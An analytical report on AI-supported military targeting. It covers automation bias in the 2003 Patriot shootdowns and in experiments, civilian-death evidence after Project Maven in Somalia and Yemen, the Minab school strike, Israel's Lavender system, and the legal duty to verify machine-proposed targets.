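The study also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45% of rounds in both groups. That figure seems to result largely from how the study counted aversion. Advice was right in about half of the rounds, so 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count apparently includes everyone who kept their original answer, even those who already agreed with the advice, so it is not evidence that cadets are hostile to software.

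### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American air-defence system Patriot tracks and classifies objects flying nearby, and can fire by itself in automatic mode. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

About a week later, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

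The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found several failures behind these incidents. The equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other air-defence systems. They operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software.

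That trust was well placed against missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But the same trust put friendly aircraft at risk, because the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties that month.

If the software mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, then over 41,000 flights it would report about two false missiles along with nine real ones. It would have classified 99.995% of friendly flights correctly, yet nearly one in five of its missile alarms would have been false. A crew told only that the software is "99.995% accurate" could not tell from that figure how often to doubt an alarm. The same arithmetic applies to any program that searches a large population for a few targets.

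*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the fullest account of the human factors in the Patriot incidents. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, examined the incidents at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley named automation bias as a cause and traced it to the organisation, where Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training didn't cover this.

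The Army's board of inquiry criticised the Patriot crews' training for its "rote drills". It concluded that the system was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Commanders had also put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, as they had done what the Army taught them to do.

In the second shootdown, the officer in charge did not intend to fire, so it was not simply a case of a person accepting a bad recommendation. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that after the Tornado was lost, units kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Then interference between radars produced a false missile on the screen. The officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile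 to hit, the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

A person had been put back into the process and gave the fatal order without realising what it would do. The board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the engagement after launch, which Hawley regarded as hindsight. The CSET study also describes a more familiar failure in some of the 2003 incidents, in which the system was in a mode that required human approval and an operator confirmed an engagement based on a wrong identification.

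Ding argues that the decisive errors came long before the war, when the Army and its contractor left known faults in the software. The Tornado's crew might have died even if the operators had been sceptical, because the operators had about a minute to decide and little independent information. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much better.

This disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Hawley also blames decisions that designers and commanders made years earlier. But it still limits what the Patriot case can prove. The crews had neither the time nor the means to check a recommendation, so the case is poor evidence about people who have both. It is much better evidence that an army can train people to defer while still stating in its manuals that a human is in control.

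### Why people give way

Of the several causes researchers have proposed for automation bias, doubt about one's own judgement has the best support. In the first drone experiment, participants who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 before it spoke, compared with 66 for those who kept their original answers. In the nine-country survey, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers on an algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, while those with perfect scores did so 18% of the time.

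That pattern is mostly sensible, since people who are bad at a task should take more advice. It becomes dangerous when the software is weakest in the cases that people also find hard, such as a blurred image or a building with an unclear purpose, because reviewers then defer to the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

Workload and time pressure may make people more likely to defer to a machine, because checking its recommendation takes effort and time. Horowitz and Kahn found that when an algorithm advised people, they changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But the harder rounds always came last, so tiredness or habit may have contributed.

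Automation bias can occur without time pressure. In the drone experiment, people could take as long as they liked over each answer, and most still deferred to the machine. In Britain, the Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, although nobody had to decide those cases in seconds. Giving reviewers more time may therefore help little if they believe the computer cannot be wrong.

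People become less watchful when a system has a good record. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked 500 recommendations and found no errors will conclude that checking is a waste of time. That is reasonable up to a point, but it depends on conditions staying the same. Patriot earned its reputation against missiles in 1991 and later had to operate among many friendly aircraft.

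Long periods without trouble also dull attention and skill. General Vane described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley adds that people who no longer do a task by hand are slower to notice when the machine does it badly. Targeting staff who stop building target files themselves could lose the familiarity that helps them notice a machine's mistakes.

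The last proposed cause, diffused responsibility, is the hardest to judge. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all have to approve a strike, each may assume that one of the others has checked the building, and all three may assume that the software has. This is plausible in any large organisation, but every participant in the experiments described here decided alone, so the results cannot confirm the effect or show how large it is.

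Orders can also make officers defer to a machine's recommendation without any bias of their own, and an experiment on individual psychology would miss that effect. If superiors authorise a 20-second check, as officers say happened in Gaza, an officer who spends 20 seconds is following instructions. Kahn and colleagues make the general point that the fault then lies with the commanders who set the procedure.

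### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

Trained staff may do better than students because they know what a missile launcher looks like and answer for their decisions. The cadets' results also suggest that some kinds of military education help. But cadets have not yet done the job, and Patriot's operators were trained soldiers too. What people learn probably matters more than whether they are in the military.

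A more serious obstacle is that the advice in the drone experiments was random, and no military would knowingly field software that was right only half the time. Suppose a reviewer is right 65% of the time and the software 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the software is right in about 83% of cases. A reviewer who deferred to the software in 67% of those disagreements, as the online participants did, would end up right about 82% of the time, compared with 90% for one who always deferred. The rate of deference that looked like gross overtrust in the experiments would therefore be too low with software this accurate.

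Being right 90% of the time is not enough reason for officers to accept everything the software recommends. The calculation treats all mistakes alike, but a wrong approval can kill a family, while a wrong rejection may only let a junior fighter go. An officer who always defers also adds no safeguard, because every software error goes through. Reviewers are useful only if they can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and an experiment with random advice provides little evidence of whether they can.

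In all of these experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. In targeting, officers often see the software's recommendation first. An officer who opens a file already labelled "missile store" has no earlier answer to defend and may never form a judgement of their own, so in this respect the experiments probably understate the danger.

These experiments may overstate deference where reviewers have evidence of their own. A targeting officer can, in principle, open recent imagery, request a drone or call another agency. How much this helps depends on how much time the officer has. A reviewer with a few seconds per target is not much better off than a student in an experiment trying to remember a symbol.

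Participants in the experiments also made fewer decisions, 10 or 12 in a sitting, and about half of the recommendations they saw were wrong. A reviewer who handles 300 targets in a shift with software that is wrong 2% of the time will see about six errors. The experiments do not reproduce the boredom of such a shift, or the reviewer's growing confidence that the next recommendation will be correct.

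Participants in the drone experiment never learned which of their answers were right. In this respect the experiment was realistic, since militaries often fail to find out whom a strike killed. Without that knowledge, an officer cannot learn when to distrust the software.

None of these studies measures the share of wrong targets that a reviewer catches, which is the most important number for human review. The figures of 80% for a careful reviewer and 20% for a hurried one are still assumptions. The experiments give reason to worry about the lower figure, particularly for people who are unsure and have nothing to check against, but they do not establish it for trained targeting staff.

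### A study that would come closer

A better experiment would use serving targeting staff, the software they normally work with and target files for which researchers know the correct answers. The files could describe buildings in the military's own country, where researchers can visit each one. Researchers would plant errors in a small share of the files, such as labelling a clinic as military or having the software fail to mark an apartment block as occupied. The experiment needs the second kind of error to test for errors of omission, which the West Point study could not measure.

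Researchers would randomly assign some reviewers to work with the software's recommendations and others to work without them. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether reviewers missed an error because they deferred to the machine or would have missed it anyway. A third group could receive the same recommendations under a human analyst's name. Within each group, some reviewers would have one minute per file and others twenty. To test the effect of sharing responsibility, some would decide alone and others would be one of several people who must sign.

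Reviewers would have to work whole shifts, because vigilance fades over hours. The test should also be part of a routine exercise, since people check more carefully when they know someone is looking for their mistakes. The researchers would record how many planted errors each reviewer caught, how many correct targets they wrongly rejected and which evidence they opened before deciding.

Such a study would need many people because realistic errors are rare. If each reviewer handled 200 files in a day and 2% contained an error, each would see only four errors. A hundred reviewers would then have 400 chances to catch one, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about four percentage points. The estimate would be less precise if some reviewers were consistently better than others. Testing six combinations of adviser and time limit would take 600 reviewer-days, not counting the test of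 shared responsibility. Although the exercise would be large, it would be a small effort for a military that plans to strike thousands of targets with the same software.

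## Has AI-supported targeting led to more civilian deaths or fewer?

Nobody outside the armed forces can yet say whether AI-supported targeting has led to more civilian deaths or fewer, and the armed forces may not know either. The best published figures come from Somalia, where recorded civilian deaths from American strikes tripled after the US began using AI in targeting. But the US had loosened its rules for those strikes a few months earlier, which could also explain the increase, and nearly every other comparison has a similar problem. The software's role is clearer in a few individual strikes.

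The number of civilian deaths equals the number of strikes multiplied by the average civilian deaths per strike, and software can raise one while lowering the other. If it doubles the number of strikes and cuts the average by a quarter, total deaths rise by half. The average is useful for judging the software, but civilians in the bombed area are affected by the total.

The targets also have to be comparable. Striking a rocket launcher in the desert endangers fewer civilians than striking a fighter in a block of flats, so a force that uses software to find more launchers will see its average civilian deaths per strike fall even if it is no more careful. Rules, terrain and the intensity of the fighting can also change the average.

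The cleanest test would compare two headquarters fighting the same enemy under the same orders, one of which got the software six months before the other. No military has published such a comparison.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle, an air base in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes that date from Katrina Manson's book and uses it to divide Airwars's records of alleged American strikes into before and after. The study appeared jointly in The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays its main figures. The deaths per strike below are calculated from those figures.

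| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

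Chance could explain the change in the share of harmful strikes. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap that large would still appear about one time in four.

The change in the rules is a bigger problem. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) reports that in 2017 the Pentagon lowered the threshold for drone strikes, let lower-ranking commanders approve them and accepted less certainty about civilian casualties. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The military also began to use private contractors more.

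A separate count by Amnesty International helps show when strikes increased. SpaceWar (2019) reports that Amnesty recorded 34 strikes in 2017 after President Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and 47 in 2018. The surge began in April 2017, so there were about 3.8 strikes a month for the rest of that year, nearly all of them before Maven could have contributed, and 3.9 a month in 2018, Maven's first full year. On these figures, the pace jumped when the rules changed, with little further change after Maven arrived. It jumped again in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. Staff may have learned to use Maven better by then, but the jump could equally reflect a decision to fight harder.

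Amnesty's count also suggests that about half of the 64 strikes "before Maven" took place under the looser rules. A better comparison would be between deaths per strike in the last nine months of 2017 and in 2018, because the rules were broadly the same in both periods. Airwars' records of individual incidents would allow this, but with only 30 or 40 strikes in each period, the answer would be rough.

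Even the basic counts are disputed. Several countries' forces operate in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that a Somali government reference to "international partners" does not prove that a strike was American. US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of attacks, but The Intercept (2020) found that the command's internal files for the first half of 2019 contained seven reports of American and allied attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

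The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes used Maven. If the software contributed to only 15 of the 153 strikes and doubled the risk of harm in each, it would have caused about two extra harmful strikes. Neither that increase nor a modest improvement would be detectable in totals like these.

Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, also gets the sequence of events right, but the figures are weak evidence that AI caused the rise.

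### The car at Barisha

The details of a single strike can sometimes be more informative than casualty totals. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in northern Syria. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press.

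Shabibi, again drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the labourers' vehicle and killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost an arm and some of the use of the other hand. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

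If this account is correct, the crew would probably not have attacked the vehicle without Maven's detection, or at least not at that moment. The detection was correct in the narrow sense that there was a vehicle on the road. The fatal step was the judgement that the vehicle was hostile, and the published account attributes the decision to attack to the commander.

Barisha would count as a success in a test of image recognition. But better detection gives a commander more possible targets, and it can lead to more civilian deaths if nobody has time to find out who is inside them. Detecting the vehicle could also have saved American lives that night if it had been carrying fighters, as the commander presumably feared.

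The US military has rarely linked Maven to particular attacks. It did so after American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, when Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that computer vision had helped identify threats. In late 2024 the military accepted that one of the strikes had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. To link those deaths to the software, an investigator would need to know whether Maven had flagged the site of that strike and whether analysts would have chosen it without Maven.

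### Two campaigns in Yemen

The United States bombed Yemen's Houthi movement in two campaigns about eight weeks apart. The enemy and the country were the same, so they make a better comparison than most. Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in the 2025 campaign, compared with 258 from all American actions in Yemen from 2002 until that campaign began, according to Middle East Eye (2025). The Yemen Data Project, which also records air strikes, gives separate figures for the two campaigns.

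| | January 2024 to January 2025 | 15 March to 6 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| President | Biden | Trump |
| US-led strikes | Fewer than 339 | 339 |
| Civilians killed | 21 | At least 238 |

On these figures, the average strike in 2025 killed 0.7 civilians, up to 11 times as many as before. Mwatana for Human Rights (2026) also found a steep rise. In *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen*, it attributes 5 deaths to the earlier operation and 208 to the later one. The Pentagon accepts that it killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*.

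The rate per strike is much less certain because the groups disagree about the number of strikes. Mwatana's report lists 930 air strikes in the earlier operation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while ACLED, a conflict-monitoring organisation, recorded only 774 "airstrike events" in both campaigns combined. One group may be counting individual bombs and the other raids.

Software is a poor explanation for the rise, because Maven was available in both campaigns. Central Command was already using it by February 2024, early in the first. Its role may have grown, since Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the number of users has more than quadrupled since the strikes that month. But the Trump administration also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of targets, according to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built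 a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Airwars saw the higher death rate as a sign of a change in American policy, The Guardian reported.

The choice of target can greatly affect the death toll. The bombing of the fuel storage facility at Ras Isa port in April 2025 killed 84 civilians, more than a third of the campaign's total. A fuel depot at a port is large, fixed and well known, so finding it did not require AI. Excluding that attack lowers the average from 0.7 deaths per strike to less than 0.5, which is still far above the earlier rate.

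The time of day can also distort such a comparison. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an analysis of 884 American and coalition air operations, in which night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Suspects are easier to find at home at night, but their families are more likely to be there too. The analysis linked the casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

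The Yemen figures show that a military with AI can kill few civilians in one year and many in the next, but not whether Maven made either campaign more or less deadly.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. The war had just begun, and parents were hurrying to the school to take their children home, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026).

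The early death tolls came from Iranian officials. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died. Reuters could not confirm that figure when it published Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. By mid-March, officials were giving totals between 168 and 180. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected that only sources tied to the regime had supplied numbers.

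Later reports still differ on the death toll but support its scale. Bloomberg's September account, carried by the Los Angeles Times, puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News, which interviewed survivors and parents, reported that 120 children and dozens of others were killed, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*.

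The basic error was the outdated military label in the targeting database. NDTV, citing The New York Times, also reports that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with a commercial image from 2018 that already showed painted walls and a football pitch, so staff may have had evidence of the school and misread it. Either way, the imagery was far older than the 90-day limit in the 2015 instruction on casualty estimates.

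Nobody needed secret intelligence to find the school. It had its own website, and online maps labelled it.

#### Were people or software to blame?

Democrats in Congress asked about AI almost at once. In March, 46 senators and then more than 120 House members wrote to the Pentagon. According to Military Times, the House members asked whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified the target.

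Former military officials told Albergotti a few days later that humans were to blame. They said analysts had failed to update the record of a fixed target, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving ones. Albergotti argues that software probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because comparing satellite images more closely, or even searching the internet, could have exposed it.

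That explanation fits the false label well, but it came out in March, before much of what officials have said. By September, people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry had said that staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and that it was then among the targets recommended for the first day. So software may have influenced when the United States attacked the school, even though people had put it on the list.

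The strike would quite possibly have happened without Maven. The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list, and planners with older tools would have seen the same false label. There is therefore little support for the claim that AI chose the school. AI may still have contributed to the deaths, because the staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence may have checked less as a result.

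#### How tempo could have mattered

The number of deaths depended on when the missiles struck as well as which building they hit. They arrived on a school morning, before all the parents could collect their children. If planners had left the site for the second or third day, it would still have been mislabeled, but the classrooms would probably have been empty. A force that can prepare 1,000 targets for the first day has less need to leave any for later.

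A longer target list is also more likely to include at least one serious error. If one label in 500 is badly wrong, a first day of 100 targets has about an 18% chance of including at least one such error, and a first day of 1,000 targets has about an 86% chance. Nobody has published the real error rate, and it may differ between short and long lists. Planners with room for only 100 targets would have chosen the most important ones, which analysts may know best or may have stopped questioning.

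Maven may have made this pace possible, but the administration chose it by demanding an overwhelming assault. Planners could have used the same software to strike 300 targets on the first day, and they could have required a recent photograph of each one.

Confidence in software may also have contributed to the Pentagon's cuts to human checks. A defence official claimed that Maven offered a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. By then the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had shrunk from 40 staff to nine. If officials cut those jobs because they trusted Maven to do the work, any resulting deaths would be partly a consequence of AI, however well the software performed. But the administration was hostile to the civilian-harm programme and might have cut it anyway. It is also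 unclear whether a review by the old team would have caught the error in Minab.

#### Where the inquiry stands

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. By 11 March several news organisations were reporting a preliminary finding that Central Command had made a targeting mistake using outdated data. Two days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside the command.

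In May Admiral Cooper told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base, and he promised transparency. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN later reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school had been the intended point of impact and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

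As of late September, the Pentagon had not released its report, although officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The report could settle several open questions, including what Maven displayed about the site and whether anyone asked for the computer-vision check that compares old images with new ones.

### How accurate is Maven's detection?

Most published figures for Maven come from Manson's reporting for Bloomberg or from her book. They concern object recognition in images, so they have little bearing on Minab, where the false label came from a database.

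| System and date | Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| First Maven models, from 2017 | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% |
| Maven, figures published in 2024 | Overall | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts |
| Maven, figures published in 2024 | Bad weather, poor visibility or shifting desert | Below 30% |
| Experimental Air Force program, 2021 (not Maven) | Real conditions | About 25%, although it rated its own confidence at 90% |

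Early versions also had trouble telling fighters from civilians, the distinction that matters most. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, one of the suppliers, found the finer categories too hard and reduced them to two, people and vehicles. The label "person" alone cannot help an analyst tell a fighter from a child. The programs later improved, especially during American support for Ukraine from 2022. None of the published figures covers the version that the military used against Iran in 2026, which may be much better.

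A single accuracy figure is also a poor measure of the danger to civilians. In a test with ten launchers and ten buses, a program that finds only two of the launchers but labels every bus correctly gets 12 out of 20, or 60%. A program that finds all ten launchers but marks eight of the buses for attack by labeling them as launchers gets the same score. To judge the risk, outsiders would need to know how often Maven mistakes civilian objects for military ones, and how often people correct those errors.

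### The case that AI reduces harm

Maven's backers hoped from the start that it would protect civilians. Its first chief, a Marine colonel, persuaded a supplier's managers that greater precision would lead to better results on the battlefield, and a colleague told Manson that American forces regularly make mistakes in war. At the sites Khan's team visited in Iraq and Syria, which were struck before Maven could have played much part, the military had often failed to detect civilians or had mistaken them for the enemy, so a tool could make many errors and still do better.

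The most direct evidence comes from the aftermath of Minab. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools Palantir then built to re-review targets have already caught some anomalies. If one of those was another school or clinic, the software may have saved many lives. But this claim comes from one anonymous source, with no count of the anomalies or false alarms.

The earlier Yemen campaign also shows that AI-supported targeting is compatible with a low rate of civilian harm. Central Command had Maven, carried out hundreds of strikes and killed 21 civilians by the Yemen Data Project's count. But the rules were stricter than in 2025 and the targets probably differed, so it would be a mistake to credit Maven with the low toll or blame it for the high one in 2025.

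Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which occasionally cause horrific accidents but have far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison may turn out to be a good one, but no military publishes the figures needed to support it, which are civilian deaths per strike with and without AI. Operators of self-driving cars can report crashes per mile driven and compare that rate with human drivers' on similar roads.

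To reduce total civilian deaths, greater precision would also have to outweigh any increase in the number of strikes. In Somalia, strikes rose by a factor of 2.4 after Maven arrived, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% just to keep the total from rising. Asked about the Somalia study, a Palantir spokesperson called the technology critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply included no figures.

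### The same test in Gaza

The effect of AI-supported targeting is even harder to isolate in Gaza than in Somalia. The Israeli high command loosened its strike rules on 7 October 2023, and the bombing then became far more intense, in a crowded territory that civilians could not easily leave. Any before-and-after count of civilian deaths reflects all of these conditions as well as any effect of the software.

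About two weeks into the war, officers reportedly got permission to adopt Lavender's lists without further research, so that permission cannot explain the earlier deaths. Other software was already in use during those two weeks, but Israel also had an AI-based targeting unit during the May 2021 war, when its limits on civilian harm were much tighter.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the rules explain everything. Permission to bomb junior fighters at home leads to few strikes if staff need days to find each one, and a list of 37,000 names leads to few strikes if officers may bomb only senior commanders. Each makes the other more deadly. In this invented example, the figures are civilian deaths per day:

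| | Names from human research | Names from software |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 2 | 4 |
| Loose limits | 10 | 60 |

With loose limits and software, 60 people die each day. Removing the software would prevent 50 of those deaths, and restoring the strict limits would prevent 56. These figures add up to more than 60 because many of the deaths required both the software and the loose limits. There is therefore no single correct figure for the share of deaths AI caused, and blaming the orders is not a defence of the software.

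Individual strikes could again be more informative. If Lavender marked someone only because a militant had given them a phone, and officers bombed that person's home after a brief check, the software's mistake led directly to the deaths, and a longer check might have prevented them. Nobody has published a list of such strikes, so their number is unknown.

Investigators could test the phone-based casualty estimates in a similar way, by asking whether the officer could still have approved the strike if the estimate had been correct. If the estimate was 15, the limit was 20 and 50 people were in the house, the error allowed the strike to go ahead, or at least removed the need to ask a superior. The test requires the original estimate, which the Israeli military presumably has on file, and a reliable count of who was inside, which it rarely tried to make.

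## What does the law require of the person who approves a strike a machine proposed?

An officer who approves a strike proposed by software has the same legal duties as one who works from a paper file. The officer must do what is feasible to check that the target is lawful, and cannot delegate that duty to the software. No treaty sets a minimum score or a minimum time for the check, so the legal argument is largely about what "feasible" requires.

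### The duty to verify and the duty of constant care

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, interprets this to mean that a force must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets.

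The duty covers mistakes about which building is being hit as well as about its legal status. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for another building. Wolf argues that the duty must therefore apply at every stage of using targeting software, from choosing the signs it looks for to locating the person it has marked.

A committee of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which reviewed that NATO campaign, said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means. On that view, better software can increase what the law requires. If a program can compare a new satellite image with an old database label in a minute, a commander will struggle to argue that the comparison wasn't feasible.

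Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. This duty covers work there is no time for during a strike, such as testing a program before using it. Just Security notes that the American and Israeli versions of the precautions rule omit "constant care". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty part of customary law, which would bind both countries anyway.

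### What if the evidence is a score?

If a program scores a man 87 out of 100, that could mean there is an 87% chance that he is a fighter, or only that he resembles known fighters more than most of his neighbours do. Such programs usually rely on proxies, signs that tend to accompany membership of an armed group but do not themselves make anyone a lawful target. A uniform is a very reliable proxy in a war between regular armies, but changing phones often is a weak one, so a program has to combine it with many others.

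The treaty requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Britain stated when it ratified the treaty that this rule applies only where substantial doubt remains. Neither version sets a numerical threshold that the officer could use to decide whether 87 is enough.

#### Must anyone know the error rate?

Somebody must measure what share of the people the program marks as fighters are civilians in order to judge which further checks are worth making. Wolf treats measuring this share of false positives as the basis for the decisions that follow. If 200 of 1,000 names on the list are wrong, a method that halves the errors would remove 100 civilians. If only 10 are wrong, it would remove five, and it would be easier to reject the method if it caused a long delay. If the error rate is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, using the program could amount to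 an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful however useful it may be.

The rate also depends on the threshold. In one of Wolf's examples, 99% of people who show every sign on the list are real targets, but only half of the real targets show every sign. A commander who accepts fewer signs will find more of the real targets but also mark more civilians as targets.

The officer who approves a strike does not have to measure the software's error rate personally. But a commander who puts the software into use before anyone has measured it can hardly claim to have done everything feasible.

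#### Must the reviewer see the intelligence?

A reviewer can't realistically retrace how a program combined dozens of weak signs. Wolf requires only that the reviewer see at least some of the data behind the score, because otherwise the reviewer has no chance of catching a mistake. Someone who sees only a name and a score can't tell a militant from a brother who now has the militant's old phone.

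The law allows staff to divide the work. Lyngaas reports that the commander or the commander's advisers have to know where the intelligence comes from, so a commander may rely on an analyst who has read the intercepts. Israel and some of its defenders similarly argue that critics of Lavender should look at the whole targeting process, in which analysts verify targets as they would without AI. If analysts did that, Lavender's score was only a lead and raises no special legal problem. But an officer told +972 Magazine that the whole check took 20 seconds, and if so, it is hard to see who verified the target.

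#### Must there be a second source?

No rule requires two sources for every target. Whether a second check is feasible depends on how often the program is wrong and how long the check takes. Suppose the check takes an hour per name and catches eight out of ten errors. If 10% of the names are wrong, 100 hours of work prevent eight wrongful strikes, or one for every 12.5 hours. If 1% are wrong, preventing one takes 125 hours. It is very hard to call 12.5 hours of checking infeasible when a wrongful strike may kill a whole family. Calling 125 hours infeasible is more arguable if the analysts could have spent that time stopping rocket fire.

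The second check must also be able to catch the kind of error the program makes. The reported check of whether Lavender's targets were male could not catch most such errors.

### Can a commander's own haste excuse a short check?

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military cannot create time pressure and then use it to justify skipping precautions. If it could, adopting faster targeting software would reduce its legal duties.

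Commanders can answer that speed is a military consideration, which they may weigh when judging what is "feasible". This argument is strong for a launcher that is about to move, but weak for a fixed site such as the school in Minab. Its strength depends on how much delaying the strike on that particular target would have hurt the military operation, which commanders can't show by citing the general tempo of the campaign.

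### Is the phone-based estimate lawful?

Israel's phone-based method estimated the number of bystanders in a building by assuming that it had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. The method therefore has less to do with the duty to verify the target than with the related duties to take feasible precautions to reduce harm to bystanders and to refrain from an attack if the expected harm is excessive. The choice to strike people at home also bears on the duty to take precautions. Wolf observes that this choice seems to maximise the harm to others.

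Just Security argues that Israel's use of the method broke the law both before and after the strikes. Before the strikes, officers did not collect intelligence they could have obtained, given that Gaza is only about 25 miles long and at most 7.5 miles wide and Israeli drones watched it around the clock. Afterwards, the military rarely counted the dead, despite warnings that the estimates were badly wrong.

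Israel's legal history supports a demanding standard. In its ruling on targeted killings, the Israeli Supreme Court called for "most thoroughly verified" information. In 2002 a strike on the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh also killed 14 bystanders. A government commission later concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put enough resources into examining the expected harm.

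The Israeli military has not publicly defended the legality of the method. The best defence is that a rough estimate is better than none. In the first days of the war, officers may have had no feasible way to get precise figures for so many strikes, and Hamas made the task harder by operating among civilians. The law requires officers to take feasible steps but does not require the results to be accurate. Constant drone coverage was of limited help because drones cannot count people indoors, and tracing the residents' phones was slow.

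This is a good defence of an urgent strike on a senior commander who may leave within minutes. It is a weaker defence of the method in general, because officers without phone data could still have used the number of pre-war residents, which is higher than the phone-based estimate for any area that people had left. The method therefore lowered the estimate of expected harm and made strikes easier to approve, which is a reason to demand better evidence for it.

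Just Security accepts that the defence may hold in some cases, perhaps many, but rejects it as a general excuse for skipping intelligence that officers could reasonably obtain. If a junior fighter sleeps at home every night, officers usually have time to look more closely. The defence weakened further once the military was warned about the model.

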